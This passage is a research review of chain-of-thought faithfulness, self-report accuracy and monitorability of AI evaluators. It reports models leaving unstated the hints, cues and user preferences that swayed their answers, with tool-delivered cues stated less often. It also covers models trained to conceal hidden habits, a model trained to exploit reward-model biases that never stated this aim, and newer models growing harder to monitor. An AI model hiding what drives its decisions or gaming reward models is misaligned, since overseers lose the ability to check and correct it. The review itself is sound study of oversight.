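Researchers can also find contradictions without planting a hint or editing anything. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as "Did film A come out later than film B?" and "Did film B come out later than film A?" Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes.

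In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to judge whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It cited India's location in the Northern Hemisphere and answered no. The same fact supports answering yes to the reversed question, but the model instead wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered no again. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs for the first question and 126 of 200 for the second.

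The models answered each question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful only if a model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors went in the same direction as its overall lean towards yes or no on that type of question. By this standard, 13.49 per cent of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a low limit on reasoning length.

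The lowest figures need careful interpretation because that version of Claude declined to answer yes or no at least once for 27 per cent of the questions, which left it fewer chances to contradict itself. When it could reason for longer, it declined less often and contradicted itself slightly more often. The researchers also estimate that about 2 per cent of the pairs are still ambiguous, so some of the few contradictions may come from faulty questions. An earlier version of the paper, with looser filtering, reported rates of 3.2 to 19.6 per cent.

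Reversing a question might also lead a model to recall different facts, in which case its stated reasons could be accurate each time. In about half of the unfaithful pairs for a typical model, the facts changed but the style of argument did not. In about 18 per cent, only the argument changed, so differences in recall can't explain those pairs.

Arcuschin and colleagues also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one example for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed to have examined the constraints carefully and concluded that only n = 1 works. The answer is right, but one failed example cannot establish it, so something other than the written argument, perhaps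 a guess, must have led the model to it. In a separate conversation, the same model recognised the step as invalid. Models that reasoned at length took fewer of these shortcuts than models from the same developers that did not.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

To score the hint test, researchers first have to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to wrong answers, using the same five kinds of hint as Yanda Chen and colleagues. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, and Young classified the chains of thought from those runs in three ways.

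The first method was a keyword search for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second added a panel of three language models, which voted on every chain of reasoning the search had missed. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The keyword search classed 74.4 per cent of the chains as faithful, the panel method 82.6 per cent and Sonnet 69.7 per cent. The keyword search's figure is the least reliable, because Young's results by type of hint imply that it should be about 82 per cent.

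| Hint | Search and panel | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Information it should not have | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Details of the grading | 80.6% | 77.7% |

The large gap for the professor's opinion comes from chains such as one where a model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and says that it "also" arrives at B. The search counts this chain as faithful because it mentions the professor, while Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because it presents the analysis rather than the professor as the reason. In 883 of the 2,034 cases with this hint, the panel method found an acknowledgement and Sonnet did not. The reverse happened twice. With metadata, Sonnet was more lenient, sometimes treating a vague phrase such as "the expected format" as a reference to the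 hint.

Young considers both readings defensible, but neither establishes what caused the answer. All of these models had answered differently without the hint, so the professor probably influenced most of them, although some may have changed their answers by chance. Where the professor did influence the answer, a chain of thought that mentions the professor but credits the chemistry identifies the right cue and understates its influence. Such a chain is still more useful than one that omits the professor, because it shows an overseer which cue to remove before running the question again.

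The choice of method also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 under the panel method, with 98.9 per cent, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3 per cent. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8 per cent under the panel method and 74.8 per cent under Sonnet, while Yanda Chen and colleagues had found 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (2026), which also reports the 74.8 per cent figure, suggests that its hints were more explicit and its definition of acknowledgement broader, and that the model may have changed in the meantime. Comparing 74.8 per cent with 39 per cent therefore can't show whether DeepSeek-R1 became more faithful.

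Young had no human labels to compare with the three methods. Sonnet is also an AI judge, and nobody has established how it decides that a hint was a reason. Young recommends publishing the range of scores from several methods, along with the exact instructions for any AI judge. The range would show how uncertain a score is, but researchers would still have to choose a definition that suits their purpose.

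### Which answers researchers count

Even when researchers agree on a method, a faithfulness score depends on which answers they include. Many analyse only questions that the model answered correctly, partly to avoid confusing unfaithful reasoning with ordinary mistakes. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out how this selection changes the score.

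Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems and gets 600 right. Researchers then alter a step in each problem's reasoning and check whether the answer changes as it should. It does so for 540 of the 600 problems the model got right and 240 of the 400 it got wrong. The score is 90 per cent for the correct answers but 78 per cent for all of them. Pan and Pan show that the gap always equals

Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

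where A is 1 if the answer responds properly to the alteration, C is 1 if the original answer was correct, and Cov is their covariance, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. Here the covariance is 0.54 − 0.78 × 0.60 = 0.072, and dividing by 0.60 gives 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

In their own tests on arithmetic problems, the gap was positive for all four models and was 7.4 points for the main one, GLM-5.3. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8 per cent of that gap, which fits the idea that easier problems produce both correct answers and better-behaved reasoning. The rest is unexplained. The gap may be a different size on other tasks, but the same formula applies, including when a researcher studies an AI judge's reasoning only on verdicts that match human labels.

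The Putnam analysis included only correct answers, so its results don't describe the models' reasoning in general. Some hint studies instead keep only the answers that switched to the hint, and those can be right or wrong depending on the hint.

### Preferences and legal authorities

Two studies from 2026 come closer to the work of a judge. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models for their views on matters such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompts included evidence of the user's leanings, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails or browsing history. This evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool.

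The researchers counted a chain of thought as open about the cue only if it included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. Mentioning the cue was not enough. If half of all answers match the preference and 60 per cent of their chains of thought include that decision, then 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 20 per cent of all answers match the preference but have no such decision in their chains of thought.

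All 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, and also when it came through a tool. The drop from user message to tool output ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, although the cue was worded identically. With tool output, every model also gave a larger share of answers that matched the preference without saying so. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this difference by at most 7 points. These results matter for judges that investigate before deciding, since they receive much of their material through tools.

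Some chains of reasoning may not mention tailoring the answer to the cue because no tailoring occurred. Each cue favoured one of two opposing sides, and between 43 and 58 per cent of the answers in each condition matched it. A model that ignored the cue and picked a side at random would match it about half the time. If tool output influenced models less, more of those matches would be coincidences and fewer chains would state a decision to tailor the answer. The researchers reduced this problem by including only cases where the model had not committed to a side without the cue, but models could still have chosen at random once the cue was present.

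In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether models' legal verdicts depend on the authority they cite. In one example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. The model judges whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violates Article 3, which prohibits torture. A model that follows the law should find a violation of Article 8 but probably not of Article 3.

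Seven open-weight models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100 per cent of their answers across four sets of legal tasks. Swapping the authority changed 30.0 to 76.7 per cent of verdicts on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, but at most 21.7 per cent on CaseHOLD, where the task is to identify what an American court decided. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor guide to whether the verdict depends on that authority.

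Their conclusion is reasonable, since the prompt told the models to name an authority and most repeated the one in the question. But the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. Half of the human rights cases involved a violation of the original article, so if the substitute article was rarely violated, a perfect judge would change only about half its verdicts. On CaseHOLD, the researchers changed only the name of a precedent, to "Doe v. Roe", so a model that reasoned from the rest of the text would be right to keep its answer. Only cases where the two authorities require different verdicts can show that a model ignored the law it cited.

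### When a task cannot be done without writing

The main reply to this evidence is that a model doesn't need to write down what it can do without writing. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. If a task needs more steps than that allows, the model has to store intermediate results in its text and read them back. The text must then carry information about those steps, though a person may not be able to understand it. A model can follow a professor's hint in a single step, but planning a complicated act of sabotage would probably require written work.

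The best test of this argument is METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple-choice, so lucky guesses were unlikely. A correct answer therefore meant that the model had used the clue.

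METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The researchers first measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing anything. If a model gave the right answer a probability of 1 per cent or less, they treated the clue as one that required written reasoning for that model. Three clues copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were so easy that every model could find the answer immediately.

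In 21,272 runs with clues that required reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is lenient, since a model would pass if it claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream and then wrote out the sum. When METR counted models as faithful only if they admitted using the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on difficult clues. An overseer could therefore see how a model got from the clue to its answer without learning that there was a clue.

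METR also gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, and asked it to detect whether the solution used a clue. It caught 99.3 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of solutions that did not use one. Most flags could still be wrong when clue use is rare. If 100 of 10,000 chains relied on a clue, o3 would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 of the rest.

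The detector did almost as well on easy clues, which the models often didn't mention. This is probably because the problems were so hard that a correct answer without a valid solution looked suspicious. The models ignored many of the clues under ordinary prompts, so METR used an unnatural prompt that made them rely on clues. METR acknowledges that this prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often.

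### What newer models can do without writing

METR's result depends on which tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and the range of such tasks is growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, links this ability to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Models with lower perplexity after their initial training reasoned better without a chain of thought. Some changes to the models' design also improved this kind of reasoning.

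The study also measured how well models can control what appears in their chains of thought. Later training by reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

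Less than a year earlier, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) had reported that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs, but warned that this advantage might be fragile. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company's Astra model scored lower than earlier models on OpenAI's standard monitoring tests.

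None of this refutes the argument from necessary reasoning, but it raises how hard a task must be for the argument to apply. A clue that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to work out in writing in 2025 may be trivial for a model released in late 2026. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore has to measure what each new model can do without writing. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, calls on all the leading companies to publish how this ability changes as perplexity improves.

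### From answering questions to judging

Judges clearly do better on some tasks when they write out their reasoning first. When GPT-4 graded mathematics answers, solving the problem first more than halved its errors, and on TradeoffBench, reasoning almost eliminated picks that the rule did not allow. On tasks like these, a judge's chain of thought probably contains steps that affected its verdict.

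A judge may not need written steps to choose the more vivid of two stories. It also needs no reasoning to use a date or an author label, as with the easy clues in METR's tests, or to favor a longer answer. The argument from necessary reasoning therefore gives little assurance that written reasoning would reveal the cues that changed judges' verdicts in the label-swap studies.

An unsupported verdict is also hard to recognise when both verdicts are defensible. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared methods of detecting whether models had relied on hints. The results depended more on the task and on access to the model's internal workings than on whether the model reasoned in words. One important property of the task was how far the correct answer limits the reasoning that can support it. An algebra answer has few valid derivations,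 but a judge can find true and relevant things to say in favour of almost any competent story. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with their method, which works best when the model can't support a wrong answer without writing something false.

Researchers can still adapt these tests to judges, for example by asking which of two stories is better and, separately, which is worse. A judge that names the same story both times has contradicted itself, even if nobody knows which story is better. But a judge that always favours the story with the newer date would pass, because it would call the newer story better and the older one worse.

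Researchers could delete a judge's reasoning and ask for the verdict again. If the verdict almost never changes, it did not depend on the reasoning, and an overseer has less cause to treat the reasoning as an account of the decision. If the verdict does change, the reasoning affected it but may still omit the original cause. For example, a recent date on one story could lead a judge to write that its prose is fresher, and that sentence could decide the verdict. Deleting the sentence would change the verdict, so the reasoning would pass the test without mentioning the date.

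## Models trained to have known preferences and asked to report them

Researchers who study existing evaluators have to estimate the decision rule from the verdicts, so when an evaluator's report doesn't match the estimated rule, the estimate may be wrong. They can avoid much of this uncertainty by training a model to give each factor a weight they chose, then asking it to report the weights it uses. In an early version of this method, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on risky or cautious choices, and the models then accurately described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues extended the method from broad tendencies to numerical weights.

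### Teaching weights through example choices

Plunkett and his co-authors invented 100 characters, each of whom always makes the same kind of choice. Macbeth chooses between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differ on five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to 100. Suppose that Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area and 90 for ceiling height, and that two condos differ only on these. On scales from 0 to 1, condo A scores 0.9 for area and 0.5 for height, and condo B scores 0.2 and 0.3. The totals are

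A: −60 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.5 = −9
B: −60 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.3 = 15,

so Macbeth takes B. The training example gives the two condos and his choice, but never the weights.

The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 such choices for each character. Each model then made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers used regression to estimate the weights behind them. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Because the models had learned the preferences well but not perfectly, the researchers compared the models' reports with the estimated weights rather than the intended ones.

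To obtain a report, the researchers showed the model another pair of options, told it to decide as the character would, and asked only for the five weights. They did this ten times per character and averaged the answers. Every choice and every report had its own conversation, so the model could not infer the weights from its earlier choices. The reported weights correlated with the weights the model used in its choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

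### The untrained model as an observer

The original models, before fine-tuning, answered the same questions. Their guesses correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the fine-tuned models were using. This works as an observer control because they have the same general knowledge of what people like in a condo but have never learned Macbeth's preferences. Since the weights are random, Macbeth is as likely to dislike space as to want it, so general knowledge doesn't help. The fine-tuned models must have drawn on something they acquired in training.

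Unlike the human observers in the study of homes and films, the untrained model saw none of the choices. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that an outsider could estimate the weights by sampling the fine-tuned model's choices, as the researchers themselves did. The control therefore shows that the fine-tuned model's reports drew on more than common sense, but not that asking the model is better than watching it choose.

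The control also doesn't show how the model produces its report. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may also have stored a fact such as "Macbeth likes high ceilings", which the model can repeat without examining how it decides. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A stored fact would still be useful to an overseer, but it could become outdated if later training changed the choices without updating the fact. The reports also describe a lasting preference, so they can't show what decided any particular choice.

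Singh and his co-authors found a similar ambiguity in a different kind of experiment, in which researchers add the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activity and ask whether the model notices an injected "thought". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the most introspective awareness of the models it tested. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Two open models that could detect real injections, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, often reported an injection in these trials too, so they may have noticed only that something was unusual.

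### Training on accurate reports

Plunkett and his co-authors next fine-tuned the models on correct answers to the question about weights. They trained the models on 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two groups and repeated the process. The correlation between reported and used weights rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini.

The improvement carried over to preferences that the researchers had not instilled. They introduced 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, and estimated the weights that the models used for them without any training on those characters. The correlation between reports and weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. However, these weights reflected the models' own ideas about what such a character would like, so another model with similar ideas might have guessed them.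 The training may have taught the models to turn those ideas into numbers more accurately without teaching them anything about how they decide.

Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models came close to the average correlation of 0.80 that Morris and his co-authors found for people choosing homes. The comparison is loose because the people had no training in reporting their weights, and because their figure averages a separate correlation for each person, while the models' figure pools 500 weights from 100 characters.

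Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to say how their answer would change if a cue were removed, which is closer to what an overseer of a judge would ask. In one of their tasks, Qwen3-8B read a story from Reddit and judged whether the user had behaved badly. The cue was whether the prompt presented the story in the first or third person. The researchers recorded how the original model's verdicts changed with the cue and used these records as the correct answers in training.

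Training a model to explain its behaviour can also change that behaviour, so that the model learns to explain an earlier version of itself. Guo and colleagues added a penalty for changes in behaviour, which reduced them but did not eliminate them. With the penalty, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than the old behaviour from which the training answers were taken. Where the old and current behaviour differed, the model described its current behaviour in 82 per cent of cases for the Reddit stories, 79 per cent for questions with a planted hint and 63 per cent for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

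Reinforcement learning can also improve explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a reward for mentioning factors that influenced a decision and leaving out those that didn't. The correlation between a factor's influence and its mention reached 0.664, and 0.691 on datasets not used in training.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one add-on that makes many related models describe what they have learned, instead of training each model separately. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known habits, such as playing down fire risks, and trained the add-on to make each copy state its habit. They then tested it on 56 models from another team, which had hidden habits and had been trained not to disclose them. An AI investigator using the add-on identified the habit 59 per cent of the time,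 compared with 53 per cent with the next-best tool.

Another of their test models is especially relevant to evaluators because its developers had trained it to exploit the biases of reward models. It reported 16 of 52 such behaviours with the add-on and 2 without it, but it never reported that their purpose was to score highly. The add-on also produced false reports. In a comparison group of models, about 16 per cent of reports claimed some form of deliberate underperformance that those models did not have.

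### Accurate reports that appeared late in training

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with invented characters on open models, whose internal workings they could inspect. They call a report faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if the process behind that behaviour also causes the report. A model that recited a separately stored fact that happened to be true would give a faithful report, but not a grounded one.

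After 1,000 training steps, Qwen3-32B's choices already followed the intended weights, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. By step 3,000, the correlation had risen to 0.92 for choices and 0.83 for reports, although the training included no examples of reports. A model can therefore act on a preference well before it can state it, and an overseer who tested only its choices would see little difference between steps 1,000 and 3,000.

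Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report. Two of them ended up with reports that were negatively correlated with their weights, and Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain why. A large Gemma model from Google produced accurate reports in some training runs, but without the delay.

The models gave these reports without reasoning first. In a single run where Qwen3-32B could reason before answering, its reports were fairly accurate even at the early stage. The early model may therefore have had the information but been unable to retrieve it in one step.

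To find out what had changed, the researchers looked at where the model stored the preferences. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. The training had added small adjustable components, called adapters, to all 64 layers, and the researchers removed them a few layers at a time to see when the preferences disappeared. In the later, more accurate model, the preferences disappeared five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the preferences must be available early enough for the layers that put things into words to use them.

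They tested this idea on Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model. When they trained all the layers, the model could not report accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, it reported much more accurately, and when they trained only later layers, the correlation was around zero or negative. This is better evidence than the comparison between two stages of training, because the researchers controlled where the model could store the preferences.

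### Whether deciding and reporting use the same parts

If the same process drives a model's choices and its reports, the same components should matter for both. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with attribution patching, which estimates how much each component contributes to an output. They gave the early and late versions of Qwen3-32B each a small adapter trained on the choices of one new character. They repeated this for other characters and kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the late-version model reported accurately.

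For each model, they turned the extra adapter up from off to fully on in small steps. At each step they calculated how sensitive the output was to every part of the adapter, and they used these sensitivities to estimate how much of the total change each part had caused. They did this once while the model was choosing and once while it was reporting, which gave two lists of scores for each model.

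They compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the scores have the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose an adapter has three parts, with scores of 3, 1 and 0 for choosing and 3, 0 and 1 for reporting. The similarity is

(3 × 3 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.9.

If the scores for choosing were 0, 1 and 3 and those for reporting 3, 1 and 0, it would be only 0.1.

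The average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36). In the models with accurate reports, both reporting and choosing depended most on parts of layer 38. In the others, reporting depended most on layer 38 and choosing on layer 49.

Because attribution scores are estimates, the researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate models needed one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share of the effect.

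The method doesn't require understanding the report, so in principle it could check one that nobody can verify. So far it can only separate groups, because many individual scores overlap. All the accurate models were built on one version of Qwen3-32B and all the inaccurate ones on another, so another difference between the versions might explain the result. Atkinson and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at 100 characters within the early version, which reported some characters' weights more accurately than others. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was weak (0.20), and its confidence interval barely excluded zero.

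Guo and his co-authors copied internal activity from one prompt into another in their own models and measured how much each change affected the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model whose explanations tracked its current behaviour, and at 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

### Asking models how they usually behave

Developers mostly want to know things about a model other than the preferences they have just trained into it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 model versions from six companies to predict their own behaviour on nine tests, on matters such as bias, lying under pressure and giving in to users. In the test of giving in, for example, a model predicted, for each of many school and university subjects, how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The researchers then calculated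 the correlation between the predicted and measured rates.

| What the predictor was shown | The model's predictions about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, the same model asked about AI in general |
| The model's measured behaviour in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28, an outside analyst |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, the same model asked about AI in general |

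The results in the first row are weak partly because of outright denial. Llama-3.3-70B's reported rate of giving in was 0 per cent in every subject, and a constant answer scores zero. Models scored higher, at 0.22, when they only had to pick which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour.

The outside analyst was another model, Claude Sonnet 4, which may be better at reading a record than some of the smaller models in the study. But the models also predicted themselves no better from their own history than from another model's. The last row is stronger evidence because it compares the same model with itself. Answers about "capable AI agents in general" were at least as accurate as answers about "you". The average of other models' self-reports was more accurate still, at 0.35. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that these self-reports mostly express a general theory of how AI assistants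 behave.

Asking models about "you" instead of AI in general did lower their estimates of harmful behaviour, by about 15 percentage points. A judge's statement that it would not favour longer answers may have the same flattering bias.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training changed that behaviour, and the improvement did not spread to other tests. A penalty like the one Guo and colleagues used might limit the change in behaviour. However, their models only had to predict whether removing one cue would change one answer, which may be much easier than estimating a rate over many situations.

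### Questionnaires that change the behaviour

Many studies have given AI models human personality questionnaires, usually based on five broad traits known as the Big Five. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared these questionnaires with questions about a specific behaviour, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. They tested each of 11 models under 54 combinations of settings and prompts, and checked whether the combinations that changed a model's answers also changed what it did.

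| Behaviour | Questionnaire and task in one conversation | In separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The figures are average correlations for the specific questions. For the Big Five, no correlation for the first three behaviours was above 0.07. The specific questions clearly worked better, but in the case of implicit bias, when a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, it tended to give more stereotyped responses.

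The sycophancy result shows how a questionnaire can seem to predict behaviour that it has changed. Models gave similar questionnaire answers in both arrangements (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one was almost unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that models tended to adopt a policy after answering a questionnaire about it. An overseer who asked a judge about its criteria and then watched it work in the same conversation could see a consistency that would be absent in ordinary use.

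Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, gave 22 open models a question such as "Is chess a sport?", inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own reply, and then asked another question about chess. The inserted word changed how likely the model was to answer yes to the second question, though not always in the same direction. Similarly, when a judge scores several items in the same conversation, its earlier scores could affect its later ones.

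Questions can also disturb a model's internal state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) trained detectors for four states, such as interest and focus, on the internal activity of eight small and medium-sized models. When they asked a model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9, the detector's reading typically moved by about three standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous answer moved it just as much. Where ratings and readings were clearly related, the reading before the question explained 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and the reading after it explained 14 per cent. The ratings therefore gave little information about the model's state before the question.

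Human personality traits may not be the right terms for describing AI models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, instead wrote a questionnaire about habits that AI models are known for, such as refusing too readily or adding unwanted disclaimers. The models' answers were very consistent, but their correlation with human ratings of the models' actual responses averaged only 0.09. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, but this figure is uncertain with only 25 models, and models that described themselves as wordier hardly wrote more words.

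Contreras also had AI judges rate the responses. On a trait that roughly amounts to being a good assistant, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings and at 0.18 with the human ratings. The gap could be due to chance, since it comes from one of several comparisons. If it is real, a developer who used AI judges to check how accurately models describe themselves would overestimate their accuracy.

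### Why trained preferences may be easier to report

Asking specific questions explains only part of the difference between these results. Even when models saw the exact test questions, their answers about themselves were no more accurate than their answers about AI in general.

What the model is asked to report probably matters more. Macbeth's preferences consist of five weights on labelled attributes, like those in the study of rental homes. How often a model gives in to users is an average over many situations, and the model may not represent that average anywhere when it answers a question. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this is why training on such rates didn't generalise. Motive may also play a part, because admitting to giving in to users conflicts with the honest and fair image that developers train models to present, while admitting to a liking for low ceilings does not.

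How a model acquired a behaviour also affects how well the model can report it. Qwen3-32B learned Macbeth's preferences from a concentrated set of examples but still needed further training before it could report them. Shenoy and colleagues tested the same hidden habits in two ways. The model described a habit in 22 to 26 per cent of its reports when they introduced the habit after training the add-on, and in 8 to 10 per cent when the habit was already present in the model on which they trained the add-on.

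A judge's preference for long answers falls between these cases. It is narrow enough to express as a single weight, but the judge probably learned it gradually from many kinds of training data, and no label in the prompt draws attention to it. None of these experiments asked a judge how much length affects its verdicts.

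## How far an overseer can rely on an evaluator's explanations

Overseers use an evaluator's explanations to predict its next verdicts, to contest verdicts it has already given, and to find influences that nobody intended. An explanation can be good for one of these purposes and useless for another, so even a judge that could state exactly how much weight it gives to length would not meet all of an overseer's needs.

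### Three uses of an explanation

Suppose a hospital uses an AI judge to approve or reject a chatbot's answers. The judge rejects one, and its stated reason is that the recommended dose is too high.

To predict which other answers the judge will reject, the hospital needs a rule that holds from case to case. It could test the explanations by showing them to some staff, showing others only the verdicts, and comparing how well each group predicts verdicts on new answers. A rule can pass this test without describing how the judge really decides. If the judge rejects answers with a casual tone, and most of the excessive doses come in those answers, "it rejects high doses" will predict well until somebody changes the chatbot's tone.

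If the chatbot's developer wants to contest this one rejection, the judge's reason has to be specific enough to check, and the verdict has to depend on it. The developer can look up the dose. If the dose is correct, the developer has grounds for an appeal, whatever led to the verdict. If the dose is wrong, correcting it should get the answer approved, unless the answer has other faults. If the judge rejects the corrected answer for a fault it could have named the first time, its first explanation was of little use to the developer.

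A verdict is harder to contest when the reasoning behind it is hidden. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) studied a commercial model's assessments of European Court of Human Rights cases. The model produced a lot of hidden reasoning, which the researchers paid for but never received. The paper points out that a fluent assessment therefore does not guarantee that its stated reasons produced the decision.

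To find a hidden influence, the hospital needs explanations that are close to complete, because it has to draw a conclusion from what they leave out. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that a brand name affects the judge's verdicts. If the judge mentions the brand in 90 per cent of explanations when it matters and never when it doesn't, one explanation without a mention lowers the probability of an influence to

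(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.09, or 9 per cent.

An overseer might start by putting the probability that a brand influenced a judge's verdict at 50 per cent. If the judge mentions influential brands only 10 per cent of the time, and never mentions brands that had no influence, an explanation that omits the brand lowers that probability only to 47 per cent. Many of the judges in the label-swap studies mentioned influential labels less than 10 per cent of the time.

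### Whether readers catch errors

Most studies of readers' reactions use AI answers to exam questions, because it is clear when such an answer is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited people who had finished high school and gave them university entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most could not solve. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they correctly judged right or wrong. The five groups, of 25 people each, saw different kinds of explanation.

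| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and his co-authors conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanations improved their judgment. It is safer to conclude from their figures that no kind of explanation helped much. Even in the best group, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. The full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 percentage points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, so people who read it did as well overall as those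 who saw both sides. The samples were also small, with about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the 7 points between the first and last rows about three times in ten.

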